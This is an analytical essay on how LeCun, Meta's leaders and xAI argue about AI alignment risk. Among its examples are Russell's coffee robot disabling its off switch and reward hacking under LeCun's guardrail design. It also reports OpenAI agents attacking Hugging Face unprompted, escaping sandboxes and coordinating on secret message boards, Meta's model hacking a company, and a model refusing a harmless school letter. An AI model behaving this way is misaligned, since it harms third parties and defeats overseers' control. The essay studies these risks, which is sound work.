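In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to some social animals. Orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, show little of it. LeCun sees no reason a machine should have it unless somebody builds it in.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it succeeds, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the probability of a switch-off is *p*, leaving the person alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*, and pressing the button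 has a value of 1. The robot therefore does best by pressing the button, however small *p* is, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Staying switched on and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may pursue both, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

LeCun replied that only an incredibly stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. In the example, a penalty larger than 1 for harming a person would make pressing the button a bad plan. He added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers could add terms to its objective when they saw bad behavior. If everything else failed, he said, people could physically attack the machine or build a second AI solely to stop it. He thought the second AI would win if the two had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat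 general ones.

Some of these answers are weaker than others. The point about delivered coffee works only for goals that can be completed, and another participant had already given a counterexample, an AI told to make as much money as possible. The penalty covers harm to people but not interference with the off switch. Zador himself pointed out that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around the switch without harming anyone, and Russell answered that designers were trying to avoid this too.

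LeCun then cited his employer, Facebook, as an example of successful correction, since it had stopped maximizing clicks, and later stopped maximizing time spent in the app, when the side effects became clear. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a company full of capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable. He agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective and concluded that objectives must be updatable. He thought they still disagreed only about how likely anyone was to build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change. Bengio suggested that a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem might satisfy LeCun but did not satisfy Russell.

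### A machine with built-in guardrails

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the kind of machine he would build instead of a language model. He calls the approach objective-driven AI. One of his own examples is a trip from an office in New York to Paris, which the machine would plan roughly as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
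2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, such as going down to the street and taking a taxi to the airport.
3. A world model predicts the states those actions would lead to. The machine learns this model mainly by observation.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states. The task cost measures how far the plan ends from the goal, and guardrail costs penalize danger at every step along the way.
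5. The actor revises the plan until the total cost is as low as possible, carries out the first action and plans again.

If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ are the predicted states, the machine looks for the actions that minimize

*C*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ),

where *C* is the task cost and *G* the guardrail cost. The world model improves with experience, but engineers hard-wire *G*, and nothing the machine learns can alter it.

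LeCun thinks this would make the machine controllable in a way that language models are not. Developers make a language model behave well by training it further on examples of good answers, but those examples can't cover every unusual request. An objective-driven machine would check the predicted results of every plan against the same guardrails before acting, even in situations outside its training.

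In the 2024 lecture LeCun described the guardrails as terms in the objective. A planner that minimizes a sum of terms can trade one for another, so it would accept some danger in return for a big enough gain on the task. In the February 2026 post he instead called the guardrails constraints that the system must obey "by construction." A planner under a constraint rejects any plan that breaks it, however well the plan would do at the task. The guardrails have to be constraints if the machine is to be unable to trade safety away.

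Even then, the guarantee covers only dangers that the world model predicts and *G* detects. In 2024, LeCun's own list of unsolved problems included how to learn cost modules and how to plan safely with inaccurate world models.

### Who writes the guardrails

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, thinks the design leaves out the hardest part. In Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he found that the 2022 paper makes only a few vague suggestions for the hard-wired cost. Some were for drives like hunger, pain and curiosity, and others would make the machine enjoy human company and praise, and dislike human pain.

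The first group raises the same problem as Russell's robot, since a machine built to avoid a low battery has a reason to stop people from withholding the charger. The second group requires someone to define joy and praise in a form that a computer can calculate. Byrnes guesses that people would label video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, and that engineers would train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the cost module. He points out that people strapped into beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the machine for it, might get a nearly perfect score. This would be reward hacking, and a powerful planner that searches for the best score is likely to find such cases.

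Bengio had raised a similar problem in 2019. LeCun had suggested that if an AI system became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives, an equally powerful system could set them instead, just as some training methods use one network to judge another's output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that optimizing against a fixed one doesn't work.

Hard-wiring is also difficult to reconcile with LeCun's earlier claim that objectives must be updatable. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, the 2022 paper says that neither learning nor "external modifications" may change the cost module. Perhaps LeCun meant that the machine could not rewrite its guardrails but its owners could. If so, the machine would have a reason to prevent any update it expected to stop its current plan, unless another guardrail covered this.

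Good guardrails may still be possible, and Byrnes is looking for some himself. But a machine like LeCun's is safe by construction only if someone has already worked out which guardrails to build into it, and working that out is most of the alignment problem.

LeCun compares alignment to lawmaking, which people have done for thousands of years. He argues that laws shape the behavior even of governments and corporations, which are more powerful than any one person, and that machines should be easier because engineers can change their objectives directly. The comparison also helps his critics, because he conceded in 2019 that control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. He also claimed that someone would have to design an existential threat deliberately. Russell replied with the example of climate change, which many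 people consider an existential threat even though nobody designed it.

Bengio (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about what to build. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* proposed systems designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, which could serve as guardrails for systems that do pursue goals. LeCun's February 2026 post replied to Bengio's argument for this approach at a summit in Delhi. LeCun thinks a system needs an objective to do anything useful, and that language models are unsafe because they have none and only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

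### Learning from accidents

LeCun doesn't expect the first guardrails to be perfect. In the 2024 lecture, he said people would solve alignment by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). He notes that early jetliners lost their wings and that engineers learned to build better ones. He has compared worrying about superhuman alignment today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920.

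This comparison contains two claims. The first is that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing roughly how it will work. That is reasonable, but LeCun published a design in 2022, so by his own standard work on its guardrails could have begun then. The second is that accidents will be small enough to learn from. Bengio doubted this in 2019, arguing that misaligned objectives did limited, local damage while the agents pursuing them were weak, but that more capable agents can better exploit gaps in their objectives and do more damage, leaving less time to react. A misaligned AI might also try to avoid being shut down, a problem aircraft engineers don't face.

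LeCun's reply is that progress will be gradual. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If he is right about the pace, engineers will get to practice on weaker systems first. Google DeepMind also assumes in its safety plan that AI will improve without sudden jumps, but it still treats misalignment as a possible route to extinction.

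### What Meta said as a company

Meta never adopted LeCun's whole argument. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* presented his architecture on the company's site, but Meta's main AI products were language models. In his Harvard lecture, LeCun showed Meta's Llama 2 and, a few slides later, said that models of this kind could not be made factual or controllable.

The company mostly argued for open weights. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, told the BBC that current models were in many ways "quite stupid" and that the existential warnings concerned systems that didn't exist yet. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine them, and that governments and large institutions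 could use their greater computing power to hold back bad actors who had the same models. He also acknowledged that Meta had business reasons. It didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and it didn't want to depend on a rival's closed technology.

LeCun defended openness in stronger terms on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), where he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else." He told his Harvard audience that regulation must not wipe out open-source AI, and that "the Good Guys' AI police" would take down any evil AI.

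Open weights, however, cause a problem for LeCun's design. Hard-wiring a guardrail may keep the machine from changing it, but anyone who has the files can remove it. LeCun wanted developers to share guardrails, which would help only if the people who downloaded the models left the guardrails in place. The argument for openness therefore relies heavily on the AI police.

Meta as a company said very little about how hard alignment was or when someone would solve it. In an April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg said that Meta would not release a model openly if its capabilities changed qualitatively and release seemed irresponsible. Meta could have withheld the weights on those grounds and kept building. Under the company's first safety framework, from February 2025, Meta would halt development of a model that reached a "critical" risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. But the framework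 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not loss of control.

### After Meta

Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The reorganization changed who LeCun reported to. In November he announced that he would leave at the end of the year, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reports that Meta was to remain a partner of his new company. His complaints, in an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, were about management and misleading benchmark results for the Llama 4 model, and he didn't leave over safety.

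The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, develops world models. Smith (2025) reported in December that it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. In June 2026, LeCun was raising $1 billion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still calling language models a dead end at a conference that July.

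His view of the danger has not changed either. In the conversation with Manyika, he said of AI systems smarter than their users that "we will still be their boss." Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on October 1, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed," and that such incidents were "totally preventable." He also called Dario Amodei "deluded." In Seoul less than two weeks later, he opposed slowing AI down and said that, with proper safety standards, building it was safer than building jets.

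LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face incident raises two problems for his argument. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so if they were only doing their task, they had chosen a harmful way to do it, which is close to what Russell warned about. And if a leading company can't build a sandbox that contains its agents, testing in sandboxes is a less reliable way to learn from mistakes than LeCun suggested in 2024. He would say that better engineers could have built a better sandbox, and he may be right about current agents.

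### Whether denial served Meta

LeCun's view that alignment is ordinary engineering suited Meta. The company was giving away models it could never recall, which would have been hard to defend if its chief scientist had thought their successors might escape human control. His warnings against regulation also helped Meta.

But Meta's interests don't explain why LeCun held this view. He was arguing for it by 2019, several years before Meta released its first Llama model, and he continued after he left the company. As part of this argument, he also claimed that language models were a dead end, which was bad publicity for a company spending billions on them. He would probably have left that out if he had been shaping his opinions to suit Meta.

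The evidence doesn't settle whether LeCun's commercial interests shaped his views on alignment. His best-known statements on the subject all date from after he joined Facebook in 2013, so they don't show what he thought before he had a stake in the answer. Even in 2019 he was defending the company's handling of its own algorithms. Since leaving, he has had a new interest, because AMI Labs gains if customers and investors believe that language models are unsafe and that his design would be safe. In February 2026 he called language models intrinsically unsafe, which suits that interest, but in Seoul he said developers could fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, which doesn't particularly help AMI Labs.

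So the coupling hypothesis explains LeCun's beliefs poorly, though it may explain why Meta could easily employ him. OpenAI or Anthropic would have had trouble keeping a chief scientist who publicly said that AI posed no special danger, because he would have been denying the company's reason to exist. Meta sold advertising and had never given that danger as its reason to exist, so he could say this for twelve years, even though he also considered the language models Meta was building doomed.

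## Meta since 2025: Mark Zuckerberg's case that safety comes from wide distribution

Before LeCun left Meta, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had begun to talk about AI in a way that LeCun rejected. Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a one-page letter of July 30, 2025, that Meta's AI systems had started to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight.

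Zuckerberg spent most of the letter on who should direct superintelligence. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to use it centrally to automate all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a "dole" of its output. He said Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to use for their own ends. His only comments on safety were that superintelligence would raise new concerns, and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it released openly. This was more guarded than his position a year earlier, when he had argued that open models should be safer than closed ones.

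Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought Meta's intentions would hardly matter. Futurism quotes his reply that if Meta brings superintelligence to everyone, including business owners, those owners will choose to automate other people's work. His point applies beyond jobs, because a company that gives everybody a general-purpose tool has little say in what they do with it. Any safety then has to come from how those people and their machines affect one another. In 2026 Zuckerberg tried to explain why those interactions would produce safety.

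### A different meaning for alignment

Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words, on August 10, 2026. It was part of a media campaign that also included an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal and interviews with selected outlets, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

Zuckerberg agrees that AI might gain enough control to endanger humanity, but he thinks other developers misunderstand how to prevent this. He describes the conventional view as the belief that, with enough time, developers can perfect the technology and produce one benevolent superintelligence. He calls this view of alignment "fundamentally flawed" because people's values conflict, so any single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others and could not be benevolent to everyone.

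Meta therefore defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety limits. As an example of the wrong approach, Zuckerberg cites a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. For safety, he relies on a balance of power. Many people and businesses would have superintelligent agents, each aligned to its owner, and the agents would compete and restrain one another as people do in markets and democracies.

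Some people in the industry do hope for a benevolent machine ruler. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI lab who thought this was the only possible future for humanity once superintelligence arrived, and she found that many in San Francisco considered it one of the better outcomes. But most alignment research has a different purpose. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for instance, aims to keep AI systems under human supervision.

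Zuckerberg is right that no AI can serve everybody's values at once, but that only concerns whose goals an AI should pursue. Developers also don't know how to make an AI reliably pursue anyone's goals. Meta's definition is close to what OpenAI's Pachocki calls goal alignment, getting a system to try to do what someone asked, which nobody has solved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and they could have done the same if OpenAI had built them for personal empowerment.

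Zuckerberg mentions the Hugging Face incident once, to support open models, which he says helped patch the vulnerabilities. Meta's own model was a more awkward example. It had hacked another company days before he published his essay, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

### Meta's own safety rationale

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg writes that he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to take away most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. He also objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He names no company, but both remarks match how critics describe Anthropic and OpenAI.

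He then makes a similar claim for Meta. He writes that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so power will shift toward institutions if those labs lead and toward individuals if Meta does. Since he treats the balance of power as the foundation of safety, he is saying that the world is safer with Meta at the frontier. This is a safety rationale from a company that had built AI for its products and had mostly justified the work by them. Meta still belongs among the developers without a safety mission because it didn't enter the field for safety reasons, but by August 2026 the line between those developers and the ones with a safety mission had become less clear.

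On the coupling hypothesis, a leader who makes this kind of argument needs a real danger that his company is well placed to remove. For Meta, concentration of power fits that description very well. Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others discuss. He proposes to address it by putting AI in everybody's hands, which Meta already planned to do.

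In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton finds that the policy proposals match Meta's commercial interests. Faster approval of data centers would help Meta build them. Fewer limits on training data would help it against lawsuits from writers and artists. Legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, would let it learn from its rivals' models. Newton discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of those rivals.

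Still, Zuckerberg had already used a version of this argument to defend open models in his 2024 letter. He had a commercial interest in making it then too, so the earlier use doesn't show whether he believes it or just finds it convenient.

### Whether use by billions would prove alignment

The most original part of Meta's essay is a claim about how people could tell that someone had solved alignment. Put as steps, it goes like this:

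1. People will not adopt a personal agent unless they trust it with sensitive details and tasks.
2. They will not trust an agent that acts against their interests.
3. So if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests.
4. That is enough to create the balance of power that keeps everyone safe.

This argument has some merit. Suppose agents carry out *n* tasks and nobody finds a serious betrayal. If the tasks are independent and typical of the ones that matter, the true rate of betrayal is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*, or one in a billion after 3 billion tasks. No laboratory runs tests on anything like this scale, and users will try things that no tester would think of.

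But the tasks have to resemble the ones that matter. Zuckerberg says his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans recipes for him and his daughter, and orders the ingredients. An agent that does all this perfectly has had few opportunities to seize anything important. Goal misgeneralization might show only in situations unlike these, and the most worrying are those in which the agent has become much more powerful.

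Bayes' rule makes the weakness easier to see. After billions of people have adopted an agent, the odds that it is aligned are

prior odds × P(adoption | aligned) / P(adoption | misaligned).

Adoption is good evidence that an agent is aligned if people would quickly drop a misaligned one, but it is almost no evidence if a misaligned agent would be just as helpful in daily life.

People also use things they don't trust, or trust things they shouldn't, and Meta has more experience of this than most companies. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, which Platformer calls more tolerated than admired. New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over dangers to children, and four US states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties. LeCun conceded in 2019 that Facebook had changed what its algorithms maximized after the side effects became clear. That change came years after Facebook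 was widely adopted.

A very capable agent would be harder to judge than a news feed. Someone who asks it to choose an insurance policy may never learn that a better one existed. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points to an obvious gap, given how Meta makes its money. An agent that quietly favored advertisers could remain popular for a long time. (Meta does plan to charge for the more capable versions of its agent, which would reduce the temptation.)

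Even perfect alignment with the user would leave out everyone else's interests. An agent that helps its owner cheat a stranger serves the owner's goals, so the owner has no reason to stop using it. Zuckerberg would answer that the stranger also has an agent, which brings the argument back to the balance of power.

Zuckerberg also grants that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals." That AI would not be anyone's personal agent, so the popularity of personal agents would not be evidence of whether it was safe. He thinks such an AI need not do harm, even if its goals are not fully aligned with many people's, as long as people have more power overall.

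### Whether agents would check one another

To show how a balance would work, Zuckerberg writes in Meta's essay that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. In cybersecurity, he says, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses first.

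Some harsh critics accept part of Zuckerberg's case. Newton calls the concentration of AI power terrifying. Chan and Ortutay quote Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who finds Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agrees with him about open-source AI. Lane argues that people need shared access to defend public systems such as voting from AI-assisted hackers, but adds that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit.

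The lawyer example works because the two sides have the same kind of power and meet in front of a judge. In biology, defenders have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a billion people have a tool that could help make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting a pandemic despite all the defenses. The chance that somebody does it in a given year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, but the example shows how good the defenses have to be when access is this wide, even if nearly everyone is harmless.

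Zuckerberg does propose defenses. Police and armed forces would have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. Governments would restrict dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than restricting knowledge, and would approve new treatments faster. Labs would keep reducing the risk in their models. He also notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That would be sensible for a crime with a few victims. In what is probably the most damaging criticism anyone has made of the essay, Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that nobody could learn from in time, such as an engineered pandemic.

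A balance also requires the two sides to be roughly equal, which access for everyone doesn't guarantee. Zuckerberg plans free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. PPC Land notes that he doesn't address what happens if nearly everybody has access but some people have far more computing power than others. A litigant with a much larger budget would still have the advantage that the superintelligent lawyers were meant to remove.

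The agents also have to be independent. A billion copies of one Meta model would share its flaws and might all fail in the same way at the same time. Zuckerberg partly recognizes this, since he says the balance would be stronger with several frontier labs whose models had different values. But copies of a model may also cooperate when they shouldn't. Platformer reports that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack coordinated their escape on secret message boards, and set the boards up again after OpenAI found and deleted them. Those agents all came from one company and worked inside its tests, so the case is weak evidence of how agents with rival owners would behave, but it does show that large numbers of agents don't automatically keep each other in check.

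### How much intelligence people would keep

Zuckerberg takes recursive self-improvement more seriously than much of the criticism suggests. In Meta's essay, he argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't let its systems direct substantial computing power toward this will fall behind. But he also warns that a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers, and become the single superintelligence he fears.

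Zuckerberg answers that people must direct the "significant majority of intelligence." He infers that Meta and other companies should build enough computing capacity to devote what they need to self-improvement to stay competitive and still commit the significant majority to people's own goals. He has moved from a majority of intelligence to a majority of computing power, and the two can be very different, as his own example shows.

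Let *s* be the share of all computing power that runs self-improving AI. Let *m* be how many times as much intelligence it gets from each unit of computing power as the AI that serves people. If the total computing power is 1, the self-improving AI has *sm* units of effective intelligence and the AI that serves people has 1 − *s*. The self-improving AI's share of the whole is

*sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*).

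If the self-improving AI has 10% of the computing power (*s*) and is 100 times as efficient (*m*), it would have 10 / 10.9, or about 92%, of the intelligence. People would have about 8%, despite having 90% of the computing power. The self-improving AI reaches half of the intelligence when *sm* equals 1 − *s*, so *s* = 1 / (*m* + 1). With *m* at 100, that is just under 1% of the computing power.

| Share of computing power for self-improving AI | Share of intelligence if twice as efficient | If 10 times as efficient | If 100 times as efficient |
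|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 25% | 40% | 77% | 97% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% | 99% |

Zuckerberg gives no figure for a "significant majority." If people had 60% and the self-improving AI were only twice as efficient, people would have less than half of the intelligence.

A company can avoid this by sharing the gains. If everyone's agent gets each improvement immediately, the efficiencies are equal and the self-improving AI's share falls back to *s*. The outcome therefore depends on how far the systems people use lag behind the ones in the lab. With *s* at 10%, people keep their majority as long as the lab's systems are less than nine times as efficient as theirs, which is a little over three doublings. If efficiency doubled every month, a lab could delay releasing its improvements by only about three months before people lost the majority, which is uncomfortably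 short for a company that wants to test its products properly.

This helps explain a passage that otherwise looks odd in a discussion of existential risk, where Zuckerberg says that from the standpoint of balance, the most dangerous thing leading labs could do is train powerful models and keep them for themselves. On his assumptions, he is right that delay has a downside. But fast release brings back the problem of a billion people having dangerous tools. It also means that each person's agent would run on a model that a self-improving AI had helped design, and if that AI had goals of its own, it might have built them into the product. People can direct the computing power meant to serve them only if someone has solved alignment in the ordinary sense.

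Meta's promise also covers only Meta. Suppose Meta had a fifth of the world's AI computing power and spent a tenth of that on self-improvement, while no other company spent any. Its self-improving AI would run on 2% of the world's AI computing power but, if it were 100 times as efficient as the rest, would have about two-thirds of the world's AI intelligence. The limit therefore has to be very low and apply to all companies combined.

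The formula is crude, since intelligence probably doesn't add up like this and people would also have laws, armies and the power switches. Several labs might achieve self-improvement at about the same time, in which case the 92% would belong to rivals. Zuckerberg raises this possibility but gives it little weight, since he sees no clear reason to expect benevolence from a superintelligence that people don't direct. Nobody knows what *m* will be, either. The factor of 100 is his example of what is theoretically possible, and his plan looks much better if gains from self-improvement turn out to be small or spread quickly.

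### Market incentives and the Muse delay

On September 15, 2026, three days after Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development, Zuckerberg (2026) replied in a post on X. He argued that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and that every lab can act on its own. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) observed that he named no other company.

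He said labs have two incentives to make their models safe and aligned. People won't want agents that are misaligned with them, so trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that set products apart, and a lab that neglects them will fall behind. Labs also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, had committed the significant majority of its computing power to serving people, and had delayed the release of Muse, its personal agent, for several months to work on safety and security. He added that Meta had done so without first asking other labs to do the same.

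That last remark is an effective criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI, because they have made most of their larger promises conditional on what others do. Meta also seems to have lost little by waiting for months on its own initiative. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Muse quickly reached the top of Apple's App Store after its release in September, and that its success pushed OpenAI to introduce a rival product.

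The delay's bearing on alignment is less clear. Zuckerberg's post doesn't explain what went wrong in Meta's tests or how the company fixed it, so outsiders can't tell whether Muse had ignored its users' instructions, leaked their data or done something else. He also delayed a release, not the training of a model. That protects the people who would have bought the product, but a model can do harm before it has customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

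Market pressure depends on what customers can see, so a lab has a good reason to fix an agent that books the wrong flight but a weaker one to look for a flaw that will appear only in a much more capable successor. Liability has a limit too, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to sue. Zuckerberg's August essay also describes a strong incentive to release quickly. He wrote that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable," and that any policy delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk to the country's leadership. A team that finds an ambiguous problem shortly before a launch will feel pressure not to delay it.

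Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg's view close to that of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang thinks a company should pause when it notices that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can." Later in September, Zuckerberg again said that companies could pause on their own and that demand would push them to ensure safety, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

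In October he again rejected a coordinated slowdown, the same week he said Meta's new Muse Wonder models had reached the frontier. His message stayed the same after Meta's rank changed, which is slight evidence against the idea that a company's place in the race determines what it says, though a month is a short time. Forlini points out that a voluntary slowdown is only as effective as its least willing member, so Meta's refusal could defeat the plan. Amodei wants a law, which Meta couldn't opt out of in the same way.

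What would make Meta stop? The August essay contains a condition of sorts. Zuckerberg wrote that all labs should carefully observe the objectives of self-improving AI and their own ability to control it, and that they should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behavior. He did not say what would count as a sign, and after the events of that summer it would be fair to ask. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review each release against them. This goes further than leaving the decision to one man, as he says himself. But he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and so can replace the directors, and their new power covers releases, not training. (Meta publishes a written safety framework as well.)

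### Alexandr Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, was much more alarming on November 22, when he wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof, made with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes Wang as saying that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

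Wang found it "hard to imagine" how people could stay in charge of fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as finding it equally hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are in every field. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely, and said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

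The post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called on elected officials to do everything they could to stop the frontier labs. Wang replied that his point was that the path was not inevitable. He said he was proud of Meta's work on safety, and cited the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's call for labs to use most of their computing power to serve people.

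In some ways Wang was only extending the August essay. Zuckerberg had also described self-improvement as the route to a superintelligence that nobody could check, and had wanted to limit the computing power behind it. The word "unconstrained" is compatible with such a limit. *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Wang urged the industry to look past safety and security and build technology that empowers people, which is almost exactly Zuckerberg's theme. Both men reject the handover that Teslo heard people in the labs discussing calmly.

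The sentence about a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people is much harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's case, because the problem it raises doesn't depend on who owns the system or how many others there are. If people can't control such a machine, giving one to everybody produces billions of uncontrollable machines. The machines might balance one another without leaving their owners much power. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI, had made nearly this objection in August. Chan and Ortutay quote him asking what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable." Three months later, Meta's chief AI officer seemed to have no answer.

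The two can still agree if Zuckerberg means something weaker. An agent that is better than any human lawyer but not 1,000 times smarter might remain under its owner's control, and a world full of such agents might be as lively and safe as he hopes. But then somebody has to keep AI from getting much smarter than that, at Meta and everywhere else. Giving people most of the computing power wouldn't prevent it. A coordinated slowdown might, but Zuckerberg has rejected that, and when Wang replied to his critics, he cited only things Meta was already doing.

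Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had already departed from Zuckerberg's position before Wang did. Platformer notes that she was among the more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed the July statement asking for an option to slow down. Meta can employ people with this view, just as it employed LeCun, who held the opposite one. But Zuckerberg's August argument is harder to reconcile with Wang's warning. If Wang is right about very powerful systems, wide distribution can't be the foundation of safety, and the reason Zuckerberg gave in August for wanting Meta to lead no longer holds.

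## xAI: Elon Musk's warnings and his claim that truth-seeking makes AI safe

At xAI, Elon Musk both argues for building superintelligence and warns about it, roles that Meta's chief executive and chief AI officer split between them. By 2014 he was calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The same month, he incorporated xAI, which set out to train such models.

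Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, reports that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. Musk now plans to call it SpaceXSI, because President Trump has told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." This section uses the original name because it is the clearest.

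Musk gave two kinds of reason for starting xAI when he launched it in July 2023. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that its overarching purpose was "just trying to understand the universe." But he also called AGI inevitable and said that spectators don't get to decide the outcome. He said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, and that he had been reluctant to join in. He said the way to build it safely was to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking."

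xAI is hard to classify because building a machine that tries to understand the universe is both its scientific aim and its safety plan, and it is unclear which of the two the company exists for. Its legal history does little to settle this. xAI began as a benefit corporation, a form that commits a company to some public good as well as profit, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up this status in 2024.

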